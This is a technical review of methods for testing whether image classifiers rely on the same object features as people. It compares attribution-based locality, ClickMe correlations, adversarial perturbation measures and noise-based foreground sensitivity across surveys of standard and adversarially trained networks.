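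Another experiment tested whether the painted parts are enough for recognition. It gave 120 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether a briefly shown picture contained an animal. Half saw parts revealed in order of ClickMe importance, and half in order of visual salience, taken from a dataset that records where people's attention goes when they view a picture without a task. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while the other group needed the full image. This suggests that the painted parts are enough to tell animals from other things, but telling apart two breeds of dog, as ImageNet requires, may depend on different parts.

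Linsley and colleagues divide a network's average correlation with the human maps by 0.58, so a network that matches people as well as they match one another scores 100%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 43.6%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. A network that shared only the players' preference for the middle of the frame could score about 31% (0.18 divided by 0.58), which is within 13 percentage points of the ResNet-50's score.

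For the network, this comparison used the strength of activity at an internal layer, which shows where the layer responds, but the output need not depend on that activity. Gradients avoid this problem, but they are grainy and painted maps are smooth, so a low correlation might reflect only this difference in texture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shrank the maps by a factor of 16 to average out the fine grain. It reports that the relation between networks' accuracy and their alignment with ClickMe maps persisted, so graininess does not explain it.

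*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes where people and networks find important features from how they use those features to choose a category. ClickMe maps record only location, so even an accurate map, like a box, cannot show whether a network relies on textures people cannot see.

A low correlation can also mean either that the network uses different features from people or that the attribution method identifies the network's features incorrectly. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), which introduced Clicktionary, found only a weak association between human importance maps and attributions from a VGG16 network, which either cause could explain. The attributions came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the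 network layer by layer.

### Where adversarial perturbations fall

An adversarial perturbation offers a way to locate features without relying on an attribution map, since anyone can verify that it changes the label. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, use perturbations to define two measures:

- Perturbation tolerance is the average L2 size of the smallest successful perturbation that a given attack finds.
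- Adversarial alignment is the average rank correlation between a successful perturbation and the human importance map of the same image.

They argue that a robust network should do well on both. If changing the network's label requires a large change to the monkey's face, people will probably notice it, and it may also make the monkey harder for them to recognise. A network might instead tolerate large perturbations but remain vulnerable to ones on the background.

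The test set contains 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ClickMe maps, each from a different category. For every photograph, the researchers ran three steps of PGD and used a binary search to find the smallest limit on the perturbation's size at which the attack still succeeded. They chose an L2 attack over a popular L∞ attack because the latter keeps only the sign of the change at each pixel, so every pixel changes by the same amount and the perturbation does not show which pixels matter most.

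An attack with only three steps is weak, so the true smallest perturbation may be smaller than the measured one. The units also make the results hard to compare with other work. The search limits ran from 0.001 to 10 and every attack succeeded, yet one adversarially trained ResNet50 had an average tolerance of 23.95. The limits and the averages are presumably on different scales, so the averages are best used to compare networks within the study.

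Adversarial alignment also depends on gradients more than it appears to. In a linear two-class network, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary runs along the gradient, so perturbation size and gradient size rank the pixels in the same order. The two rankings can differ in a deep network, but PGD still builds its perturbation from gradients. The measure shows which pixels were easiest for the attack to exploit, which may not be the ones that normally determine the label.

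### Comparing the gradient with the image

The gradients of robust networks often show recognisable outlines of the photographed object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to quantify this by measuring how closely the gradient resembles the image:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla f_y(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f_y(x)\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

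Here $f_y$ is the score of the predicted class, the angle brackets mean multiplying the image and the gradient pixel by pixel and adding the results, and $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For a two-pixel image (3, 4), a gradient of (3, 4) gives the maximum value of 5, a gradient of (1, 0) gives 3, and a gradient of (4, −3) gives 0. Because of the absolute value, reversing the sign of the whole gradient doesn't change the result, though it does change locality.

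This measure uses no human data, so it doesn't distinguish an object from its background. A gradient that reproduced the blanket perfectly could score as highly as one that reproduced the cat. A gradient that traced only the cat's outline might score poorly because the outline is a small part of the image.

Etmann and colleagues also acknowledge that the score depends on how the image is represented. Suppose a network has a gradient of (1, 0) for the image (0.9, 0.1), which gives an alignment of 0.9. Subtracting 0.5 from both pixel values and adjusting the network to compensate leaves its behaviour and gradient unchanged, but alignment falls to 0.4. Black pixels also distort the score. A gradient on the black background of a handwritten digit increases the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator, so it lowers the score even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke there.

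Etmann and colleagues tested how well the measure tracks distance to the decision boundary. They trained networks with different strengths of a penalty on the loss gradient and used 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary had higher median alignment. But within a single ImageNet network, they saw no correlation between an image's alignment and its distance to the boundary. The two were closely related on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

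On ImageNet, the products of image and gradient had a median near zero before their absolute values were taken, so the gradient resembled the photograph about as often as it resembled the photograph's negative. A higher median alignment therefore means that the products became more spread out in both directions. This measure can describe a difference between networks, but it is little help in understanding how a network handled a particular photograph.

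### Comparing the gradient with the data

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses a different reference. Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients that look meaningful to people, and earlier researchers had mostly judged them by eye. The ideal reference would be the gradient of the best possible classifier. Since nobody has that classifier, the paper uses the score of the data distribution, $\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y)$. This score is the change to the pixels that would most quickly make the image a more typical example of its class, and it is different from the class scores that a classifier outputs.

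A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, can estimate it. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's cleaned-up version of an image $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, the estimate is

$$\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

The researchers then use LPIPS, which compares another neural network's responses to two images, to measure how similar the network's gradient looks to this estimate. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity fairly well, but gradients are unusual images. The main evidence of perceptual alignment here comes from this automatic measure, not from a survey of people.

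The choice of reference also matters. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of an ideal classifier's log-probability is

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

The proxy keeps only the first term on the right. Suppose the same kinds of blanket appear equally often in cat and dog photographs. The first term includes changes that would make the blanket look more typical, and the second cancels them because they don't help distinguish cats from dogs. An ideal classifier would ignore the blanket, so its gradients would be less similar to the score there. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison only approximates alignment with the ideal classifier. The measure is better suited to detecting whether gradients have the structure of natural images than whether they fall on the right object.

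### Adding noise to the object or the background

The most direct test of whether a network depends on a region is to change that region and measure how much the output changes. Srinivas and colleagues did this with MNIST digits to which they had added the letter "A" as a distractor, adding noise to only the digit or only the letter. A standard ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet18.

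Moayeri and colleagues (2022) introduced a similar test for photographs, using RIVAL10, a dataset of ten classes with an outline of each object. They measure accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{fg}$, and with noise on the background, $a_{bg}$. If $\bar a$ is the average of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average accuracy, so RFS lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. Dividing by the largest possible gap is necessary because a network that is nearly always right, or nearly always wrong, can have only a small gap.

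| Accuracy, noise on background | Accuracy, noise on object | Gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.33 |
| 95% | 85% | 10 points | 0.50 |
| 60% | 80% | −20 points | −0.33 |

These figures are invented. The gap in the second row is half as large as in the first, but RFS is higher because accuracies that average 90% can differ by at most 20 points. A change in RFS is therefore easier to interpret alongside the two accuracies.

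Adding noise to the background can also reveal reliance on background features that lower the class score, which locality doesn't count. But pixel noise is unlike anything in ordinary photographs, so a network's output may change because of the noise itself. The output may also stay the same even though the network relies on the blanket's overall colour, which the noise preserves. Noise on the object also destroys faint textures that people can't see, so a network that relies on them can have a high RFS.

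### Does an attribution depend on the network?

An attribution that explains a network should change when random weights replace the learned ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests this by randomising the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, and comparing each new attribution with the original. A method whose map barely changes may be showing edges in the photograph regardless of what the network learned.

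According to Wang, saliency maps and integrated gradients passed this check, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed. He therefore excludes it from his locality scores.

He then ran the check on boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) with a standard ResNet50, randomising five more layers at a time until none of the trained weights remained. At each stage he computed the rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the original ones. He set no numerical threshold, but judged that BIG passed because its curve resembled those Adebayo and colleagues had published for other methods. The axis of his plot starts at about 0.4, which suggests the correlation stayed well above zero even when every layer was random, perhaps because large attributions tend to fall on the same prominent edges.

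The check is better at ruling methods out than at showing that one is right. A method that generated random noise from the network's weights would pass easily. Wang's version also ignores the signs of the attributions, which locality depends on. Passing the check therefore doesn't validate the part of BIG that gives it high recall.

### Does an attribution predict changes in the output?

Infidelity, a score that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests whether an attribution predicts the effect of changing the image. Wang defines it as

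$$\text{INFD}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N}\Big[\big(A(x)^\top\epsilon-(f_y(x+\epsilon)-f_y(x))\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the change in the class score that the attribution predicts for a perturbation $\epsilon$, and the second is the actual change. A lower value is better, but the result depends on the distribution of perturbations, $\mathcal N$. The earlier one-pixel example, $f(x)=2\min(x,0.5)$ at a brightness of 0.8, shows why. Its gradient there is 0, and the average gradient along the path from black is 1.25.

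| Change in brightness | Actual change in score | Gradient's prediction | Average gradient's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.625 |
| −0.8 (to black) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The gradient is exact for the small change, and the average gradient for the change all the way to black. Neither is exact for the change in between, but the average gradient is closer.

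Wang uses this reasoning to defend all three of his attributions. The saliency map is the best choice as the perturbations shrink towards zero. He defends integrated gradients and BIG by completeness, which guarantees the correct total change between the baseline and the image. He concedes that neither minimises infidelity over the whole path, but says the optimal method would need too much computation.

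The defence is weaker for locality than it may seem. Completeness fixes only the total of the attributions, so an attribution could assign the entire change in output to one irrelevant pixel and still satisfy it. Also, the average gradient predicts the output in the table, but locality uses the average gradient multiplied by the change in each pixel's value. That product divides the change in output along one path among the pixels and does not predict the effect of other perturbations.

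### Do gradients mark the features that matter?

An attribution is easier to test on images where the location of the informative features is known in advance. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a synthetic dataset of such images, called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the label, and the other contains a pattern that is the same for every class, so a network can classify the images accurately only by using the digit.

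The gradients of standard networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks mostly highlighted the digit. The researchers traced the standard networks' extra highlighting to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit in the same position, the leakage disappeared.

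They also tested gradients on natural photographs, for which the useful features aren't known. They trained one new network on images that kept only the pixels the original network's gradient ranked highest, and another on images that kept only the lowest-ranked pixels. If gradients mark useful features, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate. This held reasonably well for gradients from adversarially trained networks but often failed for gradients from standard ones.

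These results complicate any comparison between standard and robust networks that uses saliency maps. The standard BlockMNIST network would have poor precision when measured against a box around the digit, even though only the digit carries information about the label. If adversarial training then raised its precision, the gradient could have become a better guide to the network's features without the features changing. The standard network's gradient correctly measures how the class score responds to tiny changes in the uninformative block, but that response may have no effect on the predicted label. The noise test of Srinivas and colleagues fits this reading, since their standard network was already less sensitive to the distractor than to the digit.

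### Images that look the same to the network

Another approach looks for changes that the network ignores. Networks are invariant to a change if it leaves their internal representation the same. If a network uses the features people use, two images that it represents identically should also look alike to people. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, tested this by starting from an image of random noise and adjusting its pixels to minimise

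$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x_t)\|_2}+\lambda R(x)$$

Here $x_t$ is a target photograph, $g$ gives the responses of the network's second-to-last layer, and $R$ is an optional regulariser that favours some images over others. Alignment is the share of results that look more like the photograph than the original noise once the representations nearly match.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the later layers of standard networks have human-like invariances. Nanda and colleagues argue that the main reason was the choice of regulariser, $R$. They compared results with no regulariser, with one that favours smooth, natural-looking images, and with one that pushes the image to look as different from the target as possible. The table gives average alignment on CIFAR-10, with LPIPS used in place of human judges.

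| Network | No regulariser | Natural-looking images favoured | Dissimilar images favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, adversarially trained | 82.8% | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| InceptionV3, adversarially trained | 23.3% | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| ResNet18, standard | 0.0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |

The networks are the same in all three columns. The gap between the robust ResNet18 and InceptionV3 shrinks from 40 points without a regulariser to 14 with the one that favours natural-looking images. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regulariser, because the one that favours natural-looking images adds human-like structure that did not come from the network. They say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for alignment.

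The near-zero results in the last column call for some caution because LPIPS was used both to make the images and to evaluate them. The regulariser maximised LPIPS distance from the photograph, so some of these images may look more like the photograph to a person than their LPIPS scores suggest. The researchers surveyed people only about images made without a regulariser.

LPIPS only partly agreed with people in those surveys. On ImageNet, people matched 99.5% of the adversarially trained ResNet50's images to the photograph, but LPIPS matched 53.6%. Standard networks scored close to zero on both measures, so LPIPS still separated them from robust networks. Among the three robust networks, however, people ranked ResNet50 highest, while LPIPS ranked VGG16 highest. Small differences in LPIPS-based alignment are therefore weak evidence that one network is closer to human perception than another,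 although Srinivas and colleagues apply LPIPS to gradients rather than reconstructed photographs.

### Which measures depend on an attribution

| Measure | Evidence about the network | Reference | Must the attribution be trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | Positive attribution | Object's box | Yes |
| Correlation with ClickMe maps | Gradient or internal activity | Human importance map | Yes, or the activity must affect the output |
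| Gradient-image alignment | Gradient | The image | Yes, to count as evidence about features |
| Score-based alignment | Gradient | Diffusion model's estimate | Yes, to count as evidence about features |
| Adversarial alignment | A perturbation that changes the label | Human importance map | Partly, because gradients choose where it falls |
| Perturbation tolerance | Size of that perturbation | None | No, but the attack must be strong |
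| Relative foreground sensitivity | Accuracy under noise | Object's outline | No |
| Invariance alignment | Images with matching representations | Judgements of similarity | No, but the generating loss matters |

Relative foreground sensitivity gives the most direct evidence about which region affects the label, because it changes a region and counts the resulting errors, but it is limited by the kind of change it uses. Measures based on attributions can examine unaltered photographs and finer details, but they can't separate a change in the network's features from a change in how well its gradients reveal them. If a training method raised locality under saliency maps but left foreground sensitivity the same, cleaner gradients would be a plausible explanation. If both rose, and the network also became less sensitive to natural changes of background, the case that it had come to rely more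 on the object would be much stronger.

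## Surveys of trained models: accuracy, robustness and alignment compared

Researchers have applied several of these measures to existing networks. These surveys can show whether more accurate or more robust networks tend to be better aligned, but they are less able to show why, because the networks often differ in architecture, training data and training method all at once.

### Locality and accuracy

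Wang first measured the locality of five networks with ordinary training. He used 1,000 photographs from the test set of ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, all with a bounding box covering less than 80% of the picture. Three of the networks (SqueezeNet, VGG16 and ResNet50) are convolutional, which means they scan an image with small filters. The other two are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and combine information from all of them through a mechanism called attention. The table also gives the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained versions he examined later.

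| Network | Type | Clean accuracy, standard version | Robust accuracy, adversarially trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Convolutional | 58.1% | No version found |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 71.6% | 25.92% |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 76.1% | 34.90% |
| ViT-B32 | Transformer | 75.9% | 37.38% |
| ViT-B16 | Transformer | 81.1% | 43.04% |

The clean accuracies are for the full ImageNet test set, not for the photographs used to compute locality.

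Clean accuracy rises by 23 percentage points from SqueezeNet to ViT-B16, but the five F1 scores barely differed under each attribution. Wang plots the scores without listing them, and describes them as close to 0.5 and higher under BIG than under the other two attributions. He also scored a ResNet50 with random weights, which did about as well as the trained networks under saliency maps and integrated gradients, so only BIG distinguished it from them.

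Wang concludes that test accuracy is a poor indicator of feature alignment. He blames the networks rather than the attributions or the score, because locality does rise when a network becomes robust. This explanation is hard to accept for saliency maps and integrated gradients. A ResNet50 that classifies three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly must respond to something that distinguishes the objects, and a network with random weights has learned nothing like that. A measure that gives both the same score could easily miss a smaller difference between SqueezeNet and ViT-B16. Wang himself expects the trained networks to have learned some useful features that these two attributions can't show.

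The F1 score is also not very sensitive to differences between networks. If the box covers half the image and the attributions inside it are evenly split between positive and negative, increasing the share of positive attribution that falls in the box from 50% to 60% would raise F1 only from 0.50 to about 0.55.

The BIG scores are better evidence for Wang's conclusion, because they differed between trained and random weights but did not clearly improve with accuracy. However, they come from only five networks, and most of BIG's recall probably comes from how the method works.

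### Locality and robustness

In his other comparison, Wang applied the same selection rule and attributions to adversarially trained versions of four of the networks. Mao and colleagues had trained all four against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 and published the weights. The robust accuracies in the table were measured at that limit with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The ordinary versions have almost no robust accuracy at the same limit.

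Every robust network had higher locality than every standard network with every attribution method Wang used. The difference was largest with integrated gradients and smallest with saliency maps. Among the four robust networks, locality also rose with robust accuracy, most clearly with BIG, less clearly with integrated gradients, and barely with saliency maps.

Wang finds the saliency result unsurprising because people don't respond to an infinitesimal change in a few pixels either. That may explain why saliency maps gain little from robustness, but not why the maps' scores rose when the networks became robust and then rose no further as robust accuracy increased from 26% to 43%.

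The comparison between standard and robust networks is the more convincing of the two results. Each robust network has a standard counterpart with the same architecture, so architecture can't explain why the score rose in all four pairs. If training had no effect and the nine networks ranked in random order, the four robust ones would have a 1 in 126 chance of taking the top four places. But this calculation treats the networks as independent, and Mao and colleagues trained all four robust ones, so their other training choices could have affected all four scores.

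The trend among the robust networks is much weaker evidence. Four networks would fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24. The two transformers also have higher robust accuracy than the two convolutional networks. If something about transformers makes their attributions fit boxes better after adversarial training, the same trend would appear even if robustness had no effect on locality. Training one architecture with several perturbation limits would separate the two explanations.

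### Do the attributions improve, or the features?

Higher locality could mean that a robust network relies more on the object, or that its attributions describe the network more accurately. Wang provides some evidence on the second possibility. For one standard and three adversarially trained ResNet50s, he compared the saliency map with the gradient at the nearest boundary point he could find, and compared integrated gradients with BIG. The table gives the average L2 distance between the two attributions in each pair on ImageNet.

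| Training of the ResNet50 | Saliency map and its boundary version | Integrated gradients and BIG |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| Adversarial, L∞ limit 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| Adversarial, L∞ limit 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 3 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

Wang takes the shorter distances to mean that a robust network's ordinary attributions come closer to describing its nearby decision boundaries. But these distances depend on the size of the attributions as well as their pattern. Two gradients at right angles are 14.1 apart if each has length 10, but only 1.4 apart if each has length 1. If adversarial training only made the gradients smaller, the distances would shrink even though the attributions agreed no better. Comparing angles would avoid this problem.

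If Wang is right, part of the rise in locality could come from more accurate attributions, a possibility that the BlockMNIST experiments also raise.

### Perturbation size and location in 283 networks

Linsley and colleagues studied far more networks and used perturbations instead of attributions. Their collection included 127 convolutional networks, 123 vision transformers, 15 hybrids of the two, four adversarially trained ResNet50s and 14 networks trained to match ClickMe maps. They measured each network's perturbation tolerance and adversarial alignment.

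More accurate networks needed larger perturbations to change their labels. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and perturbation tolerance was 0.70. The most accurate network, a large transformer called EVA, reached 89.57% accuracy. It was about 22% more accurate than the adversarially trained ResNet50s and had a similar perturbation tolerance.

Adversarial alignment, by contrast, tended to fall as clean accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.53). The perturbations that fooled accurate networks tended to change parts of the image that people consider unimportant. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38, whereas EVA had −0.15. Linsley and colleagues observed that the attacks on EVA mainly changed the background.

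Transformers had significantly higher tolerance than convolutional networks but significantly lower alignment. Across the collection, networks tended to have either high tolerance and poorly aligned perturbations, or low tolerance and moderate alignment. The adversarially trained ResNet50s were a partial exception, combining high tolerance with moderate alignment. However, they were relatively inaccurate, and attacks on them still affected the surroundings at least as much as the object.

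*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 ICLR workshop poster by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, reports the same opposing trends. It is more positive about adversarial training, stating that the method significantly improved both tolerance and alignment, but it also reports that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, while training on human maps did not. The poster comes from the same research group, so it is not an independent replication.

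### How far to trust the perturbation sizes

The three-step attack may overestimate tolerance by different amounts for different networks. Suppose a perturbation of size 1 can fool either of two networks, but the attack finds one of size 1.2 for the first and 2 for the second, whose loss changes direction more sharply. The second would appear much more tolerant. If accurate networks are generally harder to attack in a few steps, the correlation of 0.70 is partly an artefact of the attack.

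Linsley and colleagues checked their results with the slower and more effective Carlini-Wagner attack on 50 convolutional networks, 50 transformers and 100 images. The rank correlation between the two attacks' results was 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment. The choice of attack therefore seems to affect the perturbations' size more than their location. But both attacks follow gradients, so they could share some errors.

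Image size could also affect the tolerance scores. The EVA model's full name indicates that it takes images 336 pixels wide, whereas many ImageNet networks take images of 224. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, the L2 distance is 1.5 times as large for the wider image. Linsley and colleagues prepared the images using each network's own procedure. If they measured distances after resizing, networks with larger inputs would appear more tolerant for this reason alone.

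Even if the trend is real, it leaves networks far from ordinary standards of robustness. Wang notes that standard versions of his networks, including the 81.1% accurate ViT-B16, have almost no robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 4/255, which researchers commonly use. Linsley and colleagues suggest that attacks on larger networks may eventually need perturbations big enough for people to notice, and their sample does include more accurate networks than Wang's.

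### Is alignment flat or falling as accuracy rises?

Wang found that locality stayed about the same as accuracy rose, while Linsley and colleagues found that adversarial alignment fell. The results differ partly because Wang's survey included no network above 81.1% accuracy, so it could not detect a decline among networks near 90%, such as EVA.

The correlation of −0.53 was also calculated across different architectures, and the large gap in alignment between convolutional networks and transformers probably accounts for some of it. If all convolutional networks had 76% accuracy and an alignment of 0.3, and all transformers had 84% accuracy and an alignment of 0, accuracy and alignment would be strongly negatively correlated even though neither varied within a group. The real data are less extreme, but it is still unclear whether raising the accuracy of one kind of network would lower its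 alignment.

Architecture alone doesn't explain the surveys' different results, because Wang's series also ran from convolutional networks to transformers without a clear fall in locality. The type of human annotation also matters, because ClickMe maps distinguish between parts of an object, while bounding boxes mark only the object as a whole. If one network relies on a monkey's face and a more accurate one relies on the fur on its back, the more accurate network could have the same share of attribution inside the box but a lower correlation with the human map.

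Earlier work supports this explanation over one based on perturbations. Linsley and colleagues cite Fel and colleagues, who compared ClickMe maps with networks' own feature importance maps and also found poorer alignment in highly accurate networks. The decline therefore appears with both attributions and perturbations when the reference is a human importance map.

The two results are compatible if the accurate networks in Wang's sample relied on the object about as much as the others but used less informative parts of it. That can't be true of EVA, whose perturbations fell mostly on the background. Wang's similar scores across networks also don't establish that the networks used the object equally, because two of his three attribution methods couldn't distinguish a trained network from a random one. A survey measuring both locality and correlation with ClickMe maps on the same networks would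 show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of human standard.

### Other kinds of human-likeness

Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, presented at a workshop in October 2025 and published in January 2026, asked whether more human-like networks are more robust. They used BrainScore, a library of benchmarks that compare networks with biological vision in three ways:

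- Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains.
- Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers and errors with people's.
- Engineering benchmarks measure its performance on tasks such as classifying ordinary, distorted or unusual images.

BrainScore had results for 434 networks, of which 240 were available. Hoak and colleagues removed 89 that were incompatible with ImageNet or their robustness software, and seven more on which AutoAttack could not run properly. That left 144 networks and 105 benchmarks. All seven contained a component modelled on the primary visual cortex. Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers overestimated the robustness of such networks, because the component interferes with gradient-based attacks. Excluding these seven avoids that error but also removes some of the networks most deliberately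 designed to resemble biological vision.

For each network, they averaged the scores within each group of benchmarks and compared these averages with its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in robust accuracy that a straight-line fit to the average score explains.

| Average score | L∞ limit 0.25/255 | L∞ limit 0.5/255 | L∞ limit 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
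| Neural | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Behavioural | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Engineering | 0.194 | 0.074 | 0.023 |

None of the three relationships was statistically significant at the largest perturbation limit, which was only a quarter of the one in Wang's survey. Hoak and colleagues chose small perturbations because larger ones would have reduced many of the networks to zero accuracy and hidden the differences between them.

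The engineering scores include ImageNet accuracy, so they indirectly test the link between accuracy and tolerance that Linsley and colleagues reported. An $R^2$ of 0.194 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and 0.023 to about 0.15. The link is therefore weaker under AutoAttack and nearly disappears as the perturbations grow. This is consistent with the concern that a three-step attack exaggerates the advantage of accurate networks, although the two surveys also differ in their networks and in how they measure robustness.

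Individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did, and some were negatively correlated with it. Among the neural benchmarks, the best predictor of robust accuracy at the largest perturbation limit was how closely a network's responses to natural textures matched recordings from V2, an early visual area. Scores based on human brain scans tended to have the most negative correlations.

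Among the engineering benchmarks, tests of whether a network classifies by shape or texture remained the most positively correlated with robustness at the largest limit. These tests use images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin texture. Robust networks were more likely to follow the outline, as people do. Some behavioural benchmarks also test the use of shape, by breaking up or rearranging an object's outline and checking whether recognition suffers. Networks that could still recognise the altered objects, which people could not, tended to be less robust.

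The colour scale of Hoak and colleagues' correlation chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, although they call some of the benchmarks strong predictors. If the scale covers the full range of correlations, the best single benchmark accounts for about 16% of the variation in the networks' robustness rankings. The researchers also examined 315 correlations, from 105 benchmarks at three limits, so about 16 would pass the usual 5% significance test even if none were real. A correlation of 0.4 across 144 networks is too large to dismiss as chance, but many of the weaker correlations could be due to chance.

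Hoak and colleagues also plotted the networks so that those with similar benchmark scores appeared close together. The robust networks formed a tight cluster, while the vulnerable ones were spread out. They infer that certain kinds of alignment lead to robustness. However, adversarial training could produce both the alignment and the robustness, since some of the 144 networks had received it. Repeating the analysis without those networks would help separate the two explanations.

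The weak averages don't contradict Wang's finding about locality, because these benchmarks don't measure which part of a photograph a network uses. The shape results come closest to measuring feature alignment. They suggest that robust networks use an object's outline more than its surface texture, but they don't show how much these networks rely on the background.

### Background reliance in robust networks

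In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) examined background reliance with their noise test. They built RIVAL10 from about 26,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested each network at seven noise levels, with ten random trials per level, for about 350,000 trials in total. To make the networks comparable, they kept each one's learned features fixed and trained a new final layer for the ten RIVAL10 classes. All the networks then classified more than 90% of the clean test images correctly.

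On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. In ResNets, adversarial training made this difference much smaller and lowered relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), which suggests that the adversarially trained ResNets used the background more than standard ones did. All the adversarially trained networks in this study were trained to resist L2 perturbations.

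Contrastive training, which teaches a network to form similar internal representations of matching images, or of an image and its caption, also lowered RFS in both ResNets and transformers. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise increased. The class of object also had a strong effect, and for pictures of ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object.

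A larger region receives more noise in total, which could bias the comparison. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with total noise equalised and obtained similar results. Another bias may remain, because noise disrupts fine texture more than outlines. If robust networks rely more on outlines, noise on the object should harm them less, and their RFS could be lower even if they use the background no more than standard networks do.

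Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, therefore provide useful additional evidence, because some of their tests do not involve noise. They compared twenty adversarially trained networks with standard ones on five benchmarks:

- RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, which they used to measure sensitivity to objects and backgrounds.
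- ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, which contain edited images that place objects on different backgrounds.
- ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects from unusual angles and in unusual positions.

Overall, the adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds and did worse when the usual link between object and background was broken. The effect was larger for networks trained against L2 perturbations than L∞ perturbations. The ObjectNet results are the hardest to interpret, because a network can fail on an unfamiliar angle without relying on the background. The edited images are more informative because they test the effect of changing the background.

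### Why the surveys disagree about robust networks

Wang's results suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely more on the object, while the RIVAL10 results suggest the opposite. The two surveys use different networks and different evidence.

| Survey | Adversarially trained networks | Evidence | Difference from standard networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Two convolutional networks and two transformers, L∞ | Positive attribution inside a box | More attribution on the object |
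| Linsley and colleagues | Four ResNet50s, L∞ | Perturbations and ClickMe maps | High tolerance, moderate alignment and lower accuracy |
| Moayeri and colleagues, RIVAL10 | ResNets, L2 | Accuracy under noise | Relatively more sensitive to the background |
| Moayeri and colleagues, five benchmarks | Twenty networks, L2 and L∞ | Noise and changed backgrounds | More reliance on the background, especially after L2 training |

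The type of adversarial training explains part of the disagreement. Wang's robust networks were all trained against L∞ perturbations, which increases background reliance less. On Salient ImageNet-1M, networks trained this way even had high sensitivity to the object relative to the background. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this exception to the dataset's variety, which weakens the link between classes and backgrounds. Wang's photographs also come from ImageNet, so both his networks and his test images may be of the kinds that show the smallest increase in background reliance.

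The type of training can't explain the whole difference, however, because the five-benchmark survey still found greater background reliance in L∞ networks overall. The kind of evidence each survey used probably matters more. Suppose 80% of a standard network's output depends on the object, but its gradients are so noisy that only half of the positive attribution falls inside a box covering half the image. A robust network depends on the object for 70% of its output, and its cleaner gradients correctly place 70% of the positive attribution inside the box. The robust network would score higher on precision locality, 0.7 against 0.5, even though it relies less on the object.

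The RIVAL10 survey offers some support for this explanation. Moayeri and colleagues report that saliency maps alone did not reveal the trends they found by adding noise. Bounding boxes can add to the problem, because water next to a ship may lie inside the ship's box and count towards locality, whereas it falls outside RIVAL10's outline of the ship and counts as background.

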